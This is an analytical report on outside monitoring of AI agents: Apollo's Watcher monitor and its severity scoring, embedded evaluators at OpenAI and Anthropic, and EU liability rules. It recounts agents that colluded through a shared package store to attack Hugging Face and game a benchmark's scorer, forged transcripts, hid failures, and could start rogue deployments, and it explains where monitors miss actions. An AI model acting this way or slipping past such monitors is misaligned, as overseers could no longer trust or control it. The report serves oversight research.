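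### From 10,000 actions to fewer than ten

Watcher passes each action through up to three stages. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives rates from Apollo's own use, which work out as follows for 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions it receives | Actions it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10,000 | about 5,500 |
| A cheap model, called triage | about 4,500 | about 3,900 |
| A stronger model, called the gateway | about 600 | about 600 |

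Fewer than 10 of the 10,000 end up blocked. Watcher either refuses these outright or asks the developer to decide.

The rules match patterns in the text of a command, so they take almost no time. There are about 60 built-in rules, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a guide for companies. These rules approve harmless commands, such as one that lists the files in a folder. A company can add its own rules, such as one that sends every deletion to a person.

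The triage model can approve an action or pass it on, but it can't block one, according to Apollo Research's *Custom grader*. The gateway model makes the decision using more of the conversation, the triage model's assessment, and the developer's recent decisions.

This order saves a lot of money. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. Like running two guard models in a row, this lowers recall, so Apollo chose a triage model that tends to send too much on to the next check.

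Watcher blocks an action only when the harm would be immediate and hard to reverse, such as sending private data to the public internet. Another set of monitors reads whole sessions in the background and looks for patterns that no single action shows, such as an agent drifting away from its task or claiming to have finished without checking its work. These monitors can use slower, better models because nobody is waiting for them.

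### The severity score

Both models score an action from 1 to 10. The score estimates how much control the user would lose if the action went ahead, including any sign that the agent has stopped following the user's wishes.

Running a project's tests scores 1. Overwriting the main copy of a team's code with a "force push", which can erase colleagues' work from the shared history, scores 7. At the default threshold of 6, the tests run and Watcher stops the push. A developer who raised the threshold to 8 would let the push through. A bank that lowered it to 4 would also stop an agent from installing a package that isn't on the bank's approved list. Apollo advises customers never to block actions that score 1 to 3 and always to block those that score 9 or 10.

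The same action can get different scores. An agent that reads a password file it doesn't need scores 5 if nothing else looks wrong. It scores higher if it has just obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, because it will probably send the passwords somewhere next. The most important factor is what the user authorised. Deleting a database is fine if the user asked for exactly that, but very serious if the agent did it as unrequested cleanup.

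Because Watcher does not use the agent's reasoning, it can miss dishonest work. Commenting out an unreliable test on the developer's own machine scores 3 on the scale, so Watcher allows it even if the agent is hiding a failure. Allowing the edit is sensible, since a developer can undo it in seconds, but a company that worries mainly about dishonesty needs another kind of check.

### Apollo's test

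Apollo measured Watcher's accuracy on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, with failures inserted at chosen levels of severity. It measured cost and delay on 7,500 tool calls from its own staff's recent work. The cheaper of Watcher's two versions is called Lite.

| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model and threshold | GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 |
| Gateway model and threshold | Claude Opus 4.7, 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 |
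| Severity 8–10 caught | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Severity 1–3 blocked | None | Under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added time | 6–8% | 8–12% |

For a team that spends $1,000 on coding agents, Watcher's default version adds $30 to $50 and Lite adds $10 to $30. Lite saves about $20 but misses about 60% more of the serious failures and makes the agent wait longer. Most companies would probably do better with the default.

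The default version caught every failure of severity 9 or 10, so all its misses were at severity 8. If the three levels were equally common in the test, it caught about 79% of the severity 8 failures.

The headline results leave out severities 4 to 7, which include the threshold. A monitor should easily separate a routine test run from a stolen password. Developers are more likely to disagree with its verdict on a severity 6 action, such as a change that breaks their colleagues' builds for an hour.

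Real use provides better evidence about false alarms than the test does. If Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, its false alarms must also be rarer than that. But dangerous actions are rare too, so a large share of the blocks could still be mistakes, as with the guard models. Apollo hasn't published what share of the blocks developers agreed with.

### What inserted failures can show

A test of the monitor needs hundreds of serious failures, and real ones are too rare. Apollo's software therefore inserted a specific failure, at a specific severity, into real sessions. Testers then know what the monitor should have caught and can compare two versions of it on the same cases. Apollo also found the real sessions more complex than the artificial tasks that researchers often use to test monitors.

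The test can't show how often Watcher would catch failures that agents produce on their own. A real mistake may result from 20 earlier steps, while an inserted one may look out of place and be easier to notice. The inserted failures also came from a list of dangers that Apollo had drawn up for Watcher to catch, so the score is little evidence of how well Watcher would catch dangers nobody thought of.

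The labels are another weak point. One Apollo researcher scored more than 100 actions by hand, and Apollo used those scores to check an automated process that scored thousands more. That process was built on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the same two families as Watcher's judges. If Claude models tend to underrate a certain kind of danger, the label and the judge could both be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would count as a success.

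Apollo also tuned the prompts, models and thresholds to get the best results on its evaluations. This is normal in product development, but it tends to inflate the final score. A fairer test would use sessions that played no part in the tuning, preferably with failures chosen by someone else.

Nobody outside Apollo seems to have published such a test. Independent tests of other products are scarce too. Agent Security Index, a catalogue of 102 products, has a field for lab results, but in November 2026 it listed them as "pending" for all 17 tools in its guardrail category.

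### Judges that belong to the labs

Watcher doesn't need a lab's permission to read an agent's actions, but its judges are models that OpenAI and Anthropic own. The default models change quickly, and an earlier set required access to Anthropic and Google. The published test used GPT-5.6 Luna for triage, but Apollo Research's *Security*, the documentation for companies that host Watcher themselves, now lists GPT-6 Luna. The 92.9% figure therefore describes a combination of models that these companies no longer get by default. The new combination may be better, but the published test didn't include it.

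A company can't just substitute another model when a judge model is retired. Apollo tells customers to get access to the exact models it lists, warns that others may work less well, and notes that a stage fails if its model is unavailable. A new judge may also use the scale differently. If it scored every action one point lower, a threshold of 6 would let through some actions that Watcher used to block. The probe on Mistral's updated chat model similarly missed prompts it used to catch. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* lists a July 2026 study of how 16 models score agents' work, which gives some idea of how much effort choosing a judge takes.

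If both labs doubled the price of the judges and the agent's price stayed the same, the added cost to customers would rise from 3–5% to 6–10%. The labs' content filters can also block a transcript, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found when they used closed models as monitors. Watcher handles some of these cases by trying a second model.

Watcher also raises privacy concerns. A company that uses only Claude Code would still send parts of its sessions, which can include source code, to OpenAI for triage. In the free version, grading and session history also run in Apollo's cloud, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*.

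A large company could run an open-weight judge on its own servers, which Apollo supports for enterprise customers. No lab could then retire the judge or raise its price. The company would have to buy the hardware and test the judge itself, so this option makes more sense for a bank than for a small software firm.

Watcher's hooks also need upkeep because OpenAI and Anthropic change how hooks work. OpenAI released hooks for Codex as a finished feature on 14 May 2026. Eleven days later, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (2026) listed ten events that could trigger a hook, up from five in April, and described a new system for checking whether the user trusts each hook. Under that system, whenever an update changes Watcher's hooks, developers have to approve them again before Codex will run them. OpenAI's *Hooks* also warns that the format of the saved conversation is "not a stable interface".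 Anthropic has changed the words a hook uses to give its decision from "approve" and "block" to "allow" and "deny".

Some builders share the work of keeping monitors connected to coding agents. The security company Checkmarx publishes *ast-cx-hooks*, a free library that translates one set of rules into the formats of seven coding agents. When Claude Code changes its format, one update to the library can repair every monitor that uses it. The update restores only the connection, so Apollo still has to retest the judges.

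### Working for the labs it monitors

Apollo also works with the companies whose agents it monitors. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes a July 2026 pilot in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic's own monitor for Claude Code. Apollo works with the team behind OpenAI's equivalent too, and it evaluates models for the labs. On Apollo's product page, *Hand more work to AI agents, securely*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba praises Apollo's scheming research and adds, "I'm glad OpenAI is working with them."

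Through this arrangement, Apollo learns how the labs' agents and monitors fail, and it can use those lessons in Watcher. The labs' engineers can also warn Apollo before a hook changes. Users who never install Watcher benefit too if Apollo's tests improve the monitors that come with Claude Code and Codex.

The objection is that Apollo has a lot to lose by angering a lab. Anthropic or OpenAI could end a project, restrict access or stop helping with the hooks, and each sells an agent whose built-in monitor competes with Watcher. If Apollo found that one lab's agent caused far more damage than the other's, publishing the comparison would be commercially awkward. This could influence what Apollo chooses to study even without any pressure from the lab.

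This conflict seems less serious for Watcher than for a report on whether a model is safe. A customer whose database disappears will notice regardless of Apollo's relations with the lab, and can stop using the product. Outsiders can't check a safety report this way. Apollo could still reassure customers by disclosing how much of its income comes from each lab and by letting a third party run the accuracy test.

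Apollo's main argument for an outside monitor is that a lab's built-in one uses a model from the same company as the agent. In its experience, GPT models are too suspicious, and Claude models rely too much on their own reasoning. This is a good reason to mix models, but the default gateway is Claude Opus 4.7, so for Claude Code users, a model from the agent's own developer still makes the final decision. A customer who chose Watcher mainly for its independence has good reason to consider a different gateway, though that means giving up the tested settings.

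### Other tools and their owners

Most guardrail products check text rather than the consequences of an action. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a cloud service, filters harmful content, blocks topics the customer has banned and removes personal data. It works with models on Amazon's Bedrock platform and elsewhere. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia that developers can run themselves, lets them program similar limits on topics and unsafe requests. A bank could use either one to keep a chatbot from giving investment advice, a job Watcher isn't designed for. But a command that deletes a customer database contains no offensive words or banned topics. Watcher's judges consider what the user asked for and which database would be deleted, because the danger depends on both.

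GuardClaw, a community tool, is a closer alternative to Watcher. According to its *Supported Agents*, it scores actions through hooks in seven coding agents. A developer can use it without buying anything from a security company, but would have to find out how accurate it is.

The labs are also giving outside tools more places to connect. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced inference hooks, which let Claude Enterprise customers have their own security server approve or block every prompt and tool result before it reaches Claude. Until then, only Claude Code's hooks offered this kind of control. The server never receives system prompts or Anthropic's internal context (Anthropic, *Inference hooks*, technical documentation, 2026).

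In Anthropic's inspection feature, the decision whether to block data comes from a server the customer chooses, though Anthropic controls what data that server receives. TNW's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* is therefore only half right in presenting the feature as Anthropic building the control layer itself instead of leaving it to third parties. By October, the security company Palo Alto Networks was offering a product that connects to the feature, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*.

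Many of the independent companies in this market now have new owners.

| Company | Buyer | Kind of buyer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Security | Completed July 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | Security | By November 2026 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Security | By November 2026 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Networking and security | By November 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI lab | Announced early 2026 |
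| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Software platform | August 2026 |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security | Announced November 2026 |

CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode cost a reported $495 million (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). Of the 102 tools in the Agent Security Index catalogue, 28 have been acquired or belong to a parent company. SecurityWeek counted 13 security deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

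OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates the clearest conflict of interest, because Promptfoo makes tools for testing AI applications and OpenAI sells the models behind many of them. OpenAI says it will keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software. Outsiders can inspect that software for favouritism, but it is harder for them to see which tests OpenAI funds.

A security company doesn't have the same reason to be lenient toward a particular lab's model. The greater risk for its customers is that it will bundle the tool into a larger package or stop maintaining it. On 9 July 2026, the maintainers of LLM Guard, an open-source scanner owned by a larger company, archived the project and announced that they would no longer develop it. Anyone can still copy the code, but a monitor like Watcher would be harder to keep running that way, because someone would have to pay for its judges and test every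 replacement.

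## Outside evaluators admitted by the labs

A monitor like Watcher covers agents that run on a customer's machines. Labs also run agents on their own servers, often with models they haven't released, and outsiders can study these agents only by invitation. OpenAI invited three researchers after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic went further that autumn and gave a team from the nonprofit METR roughly the same access as an employee.

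### The break-in

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for other agents through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

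*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They believed the program would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI's version apparently had no such check.

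### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out an investigation at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues cite it as a sign of how little authority auditors have. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. These facts are correct, but the investigators' own report adds details that change how to interpret them.

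OpenAI first offered the investigators two days with about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how the other agents behaved. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

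An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun an agent under altered conditions to find out why it had joined the attack. They did get raw chains of thought, which ordinary API customers don't.

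Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already published in a post on investigating such incidents. They covered which models took part, the models' instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models hid what they did or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the incident. That question could help a company shift blame to a benchmark, but it was fair because the impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

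The omissions are a bigger problem than the seventh question. The agreement left out three topics from METR's post:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training

It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the safeguards, which was unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it learned of the breach only a week later. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's account before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit.

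Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also credits the security company CrowdStrike with validating key findings, although CrowdStrike did so as OpenAI's adviser. No law required OpenAI to admit outside investigators. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach didn't even have to be reported under California's SB 53, which requires reports only of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

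### A suspect among the investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An auditor with the same transcripts but an ordinary budget would have learned much less from them.

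GPT-5.6 Sol was also the other model in the attack, running about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of their analysis agents lying, but aren't confident they would have caught it.

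The evidence was also open to tampering. Some attackers had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

A second model from another developer could have checked some of Sol's reading. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor's API, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own servers. Such a check seems worth writing into the terms of the next investigation.

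### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speedup is due to AI. The answer depends on internal figures that are not available through an API. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

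METR's best estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

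METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. On a simple reading, the R&D would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI's help and 2 with it. But METR considers this split very uncertain, and readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

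The redacted material included estimates of how much progress comes from better algorithms, which could help a rival decide where to invest. Someone worried about the speed of AI development would probably not want Anthropic to publish them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular deletion served. A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion. That would expose the secrets to a few more people, but the public would depend less on one organisation's judgment.

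METR's access let it compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

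In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR examined. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But Anthropic wants credit for its safety work, so it has an obvious interest in what such a check would show.

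| | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Seven agreed questions, one added by OpenAI, which also set the dates | Anthropic dropped one planned check |
| What evaluators could run | Analysis agents on supplied data, but not the main model | Data analysis, mostly, with free tokens |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
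| Disclosure of redactions | Evaluators could state whether important ones remained undescribed | Evaluators could state whether findings depended on them |
| Payment | No fee, about $400,000 in API credits | No fee, free tokens |
| Tool left in use | None announced | None announced |

### From visits to residence

The last row of the table shows how these tools differ from those in earlier sections. The investigators at OpenAI built a message database and a way to reconstruct the time of each action, but only for one set of transcripts. A guard model or a hook keeps checking new cases after its builder has finished work on it.

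Some visits lead to lasting repairs. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking a lab's internal monitoring of its agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has reported patching those that affected its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. The lab's engineers own the repaired monitor, and outsiders need another invitation to check whether it still works after the next model arrives.

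Findings also go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but couldn't make them highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

Embedded evaluators are meant to stay at the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them watching models during training, following decisions about their release and talking directly to staff. Such evaluators might have caught OpenAI's agents using unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators at OpenAI could only reconstruct this activity afterwards.

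In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research has also announced a move towards embedded evaluations.

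Funding for this work is growing fast. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation. METR, which relies on donations, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

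### What Europe asks for

The European Union has tried to make access less dependent on goodwill. Companies can use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Signatories commit to giving "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to three things:

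- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chains of thought, where they exist
- the version "with the fewest safety mitigations", along with its chains of thought

The third item matters because safeguards can hide a model's capabilities. An evaluator who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a dangerous virus may learn only that it refuses. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, would show whether the model can provide that help.

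Signatories also commit to having outside evaluators test a model as part of its risk assessment. A company can skip both duties for a model that counts as similarly safe to or safer than one it has already assessed, and can skip the outside tests if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators using criteria it publishes, and the code doesn't define "adequate" numerically.

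The access provision would probably have done little in the Hugging Face case. It covers versions of a model that are on the market, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Evaluators could have invoked it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but Sol accounted for only about one in 20 of the attacking agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can demand access to a model for an evaluation or appoint independent experts to carry one out.

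The Commission's powers seem unlikely to explain the main expansion of access since then. METR's assessment began ten days after they took effect, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) traces the embedded programme to an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The Commission's powers may matter more when a company refuses access, because METR has no comparable powers.

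### A few insiders or many outsiders

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

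METR's November reports weaken the first charge. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have reported that the company redacted most of the key evidence, or to have questioned the company's judgment about a safety threshold. The charge about authority is much stronger. Anthropic told the evaluator to drop the check on computing power halfway through, which a bank can't do with its supervisor's questions.

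The need for future invitations also affects what evaluators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fees, but it can't study the inside of labs if they deny it access. Accenture has a different problem, because it helps businesses adopt AI and so benefits when customers trust the models.

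Giving hundreds of groups the same access would reduce dependence on a few favoured evaluators but create hundreds of places where secrets could leak. In 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Working on a lab's premises with the lab's laptops lowers the risk of leaks, which is one reason deep access tends to go to small teams.

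Outsiders with less access can choose their own questions, publish everything and repeat each other's tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because the transcripts are private. In a bias audit, extra queries help more than seeing the model's internals.

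The best division of work probably depends on the question. Only people with inside access can establish what a lab's unreleased agents did last month, or whether its public risk report matches the private one. A wide range of outsiders is better placed to find out how a released model treats the public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted a few evaluators but tightened the rules on how everyone else could use their models' reasoning. Giving six people at METR more access doesn't make up for those restrictions, because they can't ask all the questions that thousands of researchers would.

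Insiders could do more to help outsiders. Wijk and colleagues have shown that impossible tasks, long running times and a shared place to leave messages can lead agents to cheat together. A university could build a harmless version of this setup with impossible programming puzzles, run it on GPT-5.6 Sol and several open-weight models, and publish every transcript from the open-weight models. It wouldn't need OpenAI to agree to its questions, and it could study what the agents would do under different circumstances, which OpenAI's agreement left out.

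## Who is liable when an outside monitor fails

Outside evaluators mostly produce reports, but guard models and monitors run inside products. When one of these tools misses something, a person can get hurt and will want to know who has to pay.

Suppose a German company launches a household-advice app in January 2027, using an open-weight model it downloaded. Two outside tools check every reply. One is a free guard model from an AI lab, which applies a policy the company wrote. The other is a paid service that rates each reply's danger from 1 to 10. The app blocks any reply that the guard flags or the service rates 6 or above. A user asks how to clean a shower, and the app recommends mixing two products that give off a toxic gas. The guard labels the reply safe and the service rates it 4, so the app doesn't block it. The user is left with €40,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

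Under the EU's new rules, the user has a good chance of recovering the full amount from the company without showing that anyone was careless. Recovering it from the builder of either monitor would be harder.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

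Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The company is the app's manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components it built into the app, including both monitors. A component maker can be liable too if a defect in its component made the whole product defective.

| Party | Position under the Directive | Likely defence |
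|---|---|---|
| The company | Manufacturer of the app | The harm came from information, which isn't a product |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Possible component maker | The model is free software supplied non-commercially |
| The lab that released the guard | Possible component maker | The same, or the company's policy caused the miss |
| The monitoring service | Component maker | The service worked as well as anyone could expect |

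The company has a serious defence. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, exclude information such as the content of e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old law, that a newspaper wasn't a defective product when its health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The company could argue that its cleaning tip was also just bad advice.

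The user could answer that the app wrote the advice itself. The recitals class AI systems as software, and under them a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour". This seems the better argument, because the app's advice and its safety checks both failed. But no court has applied the new rules yet, and the company could still cite the horseradish case.

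### Is a monitor defective every time it misses?

Under European Union product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and a guard model also fits the description well.

A single miss doesn't settle whether a guard is defective. A guard with 90% recall will miss about ten of every 100 harmful replies, even when it performs exactly as its builder measured. If the public can expect only 90% recall, the user has to show more than one miss, such as evidence that the guard misses nearly all dangerous household advice. If the public expects a safety product to stop obvious dangers, one missed poison warning might be enough. The second standard is closer to how people think about smoke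 alarms, but it would make nearly every guard on the market defective.

A builder's own figures may affect what people can expect of a monitor. If the builder advertises that its service catches 93% of serious failures, but tests show that it catches 60% on household advice, the gap would considerably strengthen a user's claim. Warnings in the documentation can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a monitor isn't defective merely because someone has released a better one.

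Component makers have another defence when the fault lies in the product's design or in instructions from its manufacturer. If the company's policy for the guard covered violence and self-harm but left out household chemicals, the lab could reasonably blame the company's design. The monitoring service could use the same defence if the company had raised the alarm threshold against the service's advice.

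There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a published outside test can raise the legal standard even for a builder that missed or ignored it. For example, *SafePyramid* showed that gpt-oss-safeguard usually goes wrong when a long policy has many exceptions. A company that gives the model such a policy will now struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness.

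### When a free guard is exempt

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting a program in an open repository doesn't by itself bring it under the rules, and nonprofits are in principle exempt. A volunteer who publishes a change detector for free should therefore face little risk of liability under the Directive.

A volunteer could lose the exemption by accident. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free monitor that keeps users' chats to train a different product would probably fall under the rules.

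It is much less clear whether a lab's free guard is exempt. The lab doesn't charge for the guard or offer support for downloaded copies. But a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it, as with the free products in sponsoring campaigns that the recitals mention. A lab that sells access to its models also has a business interest in being known for safety tools. The licence matters too, because the recitals describe free software as software that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Apache 2.0 meets that description, but Meta's Llama 4 licence fits it less well because it requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

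The guard's release date could also help the lab. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, before the new rules. The old directive governs claims against OpenAI if that release counts as when the guard was placed on the market, but the new rules could apply if each later download counts as a new product.

A manufacturer that builds exempt software, such as a monitor, into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, even though the volunteer or nonprofit who wrote it is not. It is sensible for the manufacturer to bear this risk because it chose the software, could test it and earned money from the product.

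### Updates and changes to the model

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. For software, this defence fails while the manufacturer still controls the product, including through the ability to supply updates. It also fails if the defect comes from a lack of updates that the product needed to stay safe. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by not providing them.

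The company can replace the guard in its app, so it remains responsible if the guard falls behind. A company that still ships LLM Guard can't use the fact that the tool's maintainers have abandoned it as an excuse. The monitoring service's builder also keeps control, because the service runs on the builder's servers. The lab has less control than it appears to, because it can publish new weights but can't install them on the company's machines. The recitals excuse a manufacturer when installation is beyond its control.

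Fine-tuning can make the company a manufacturer of the guard. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't change. This can be proved for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is hard to prove for a neural network, where a small change to the weights can affect every answer.

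### What the Directive doesn't cover

The rules cover the user's hospital bill and would also cover a ruined carpet. They don't cover many other failures by a monitor, because only private individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What a monitor fails to stop | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Advice that physically injures a user | Yes, if the app counts as defective |
| A chatbot that causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, on the same condition |
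| An agent that deletes family photos with no backup | Yes |
| A coding agent that deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is professional |
| An assistant that loses a client's money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent that leaks private messages | No, though data protection law may apply |

These exclusions leave out most of the harm that monitors for coding agents are meant to prevent. If Watcher let an agent wipe a bank's database, the bank would have to rely on its contract with Apollo or on ordinary national law. The same goes for the financial firm whose assistant made an unauthorised transaction. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

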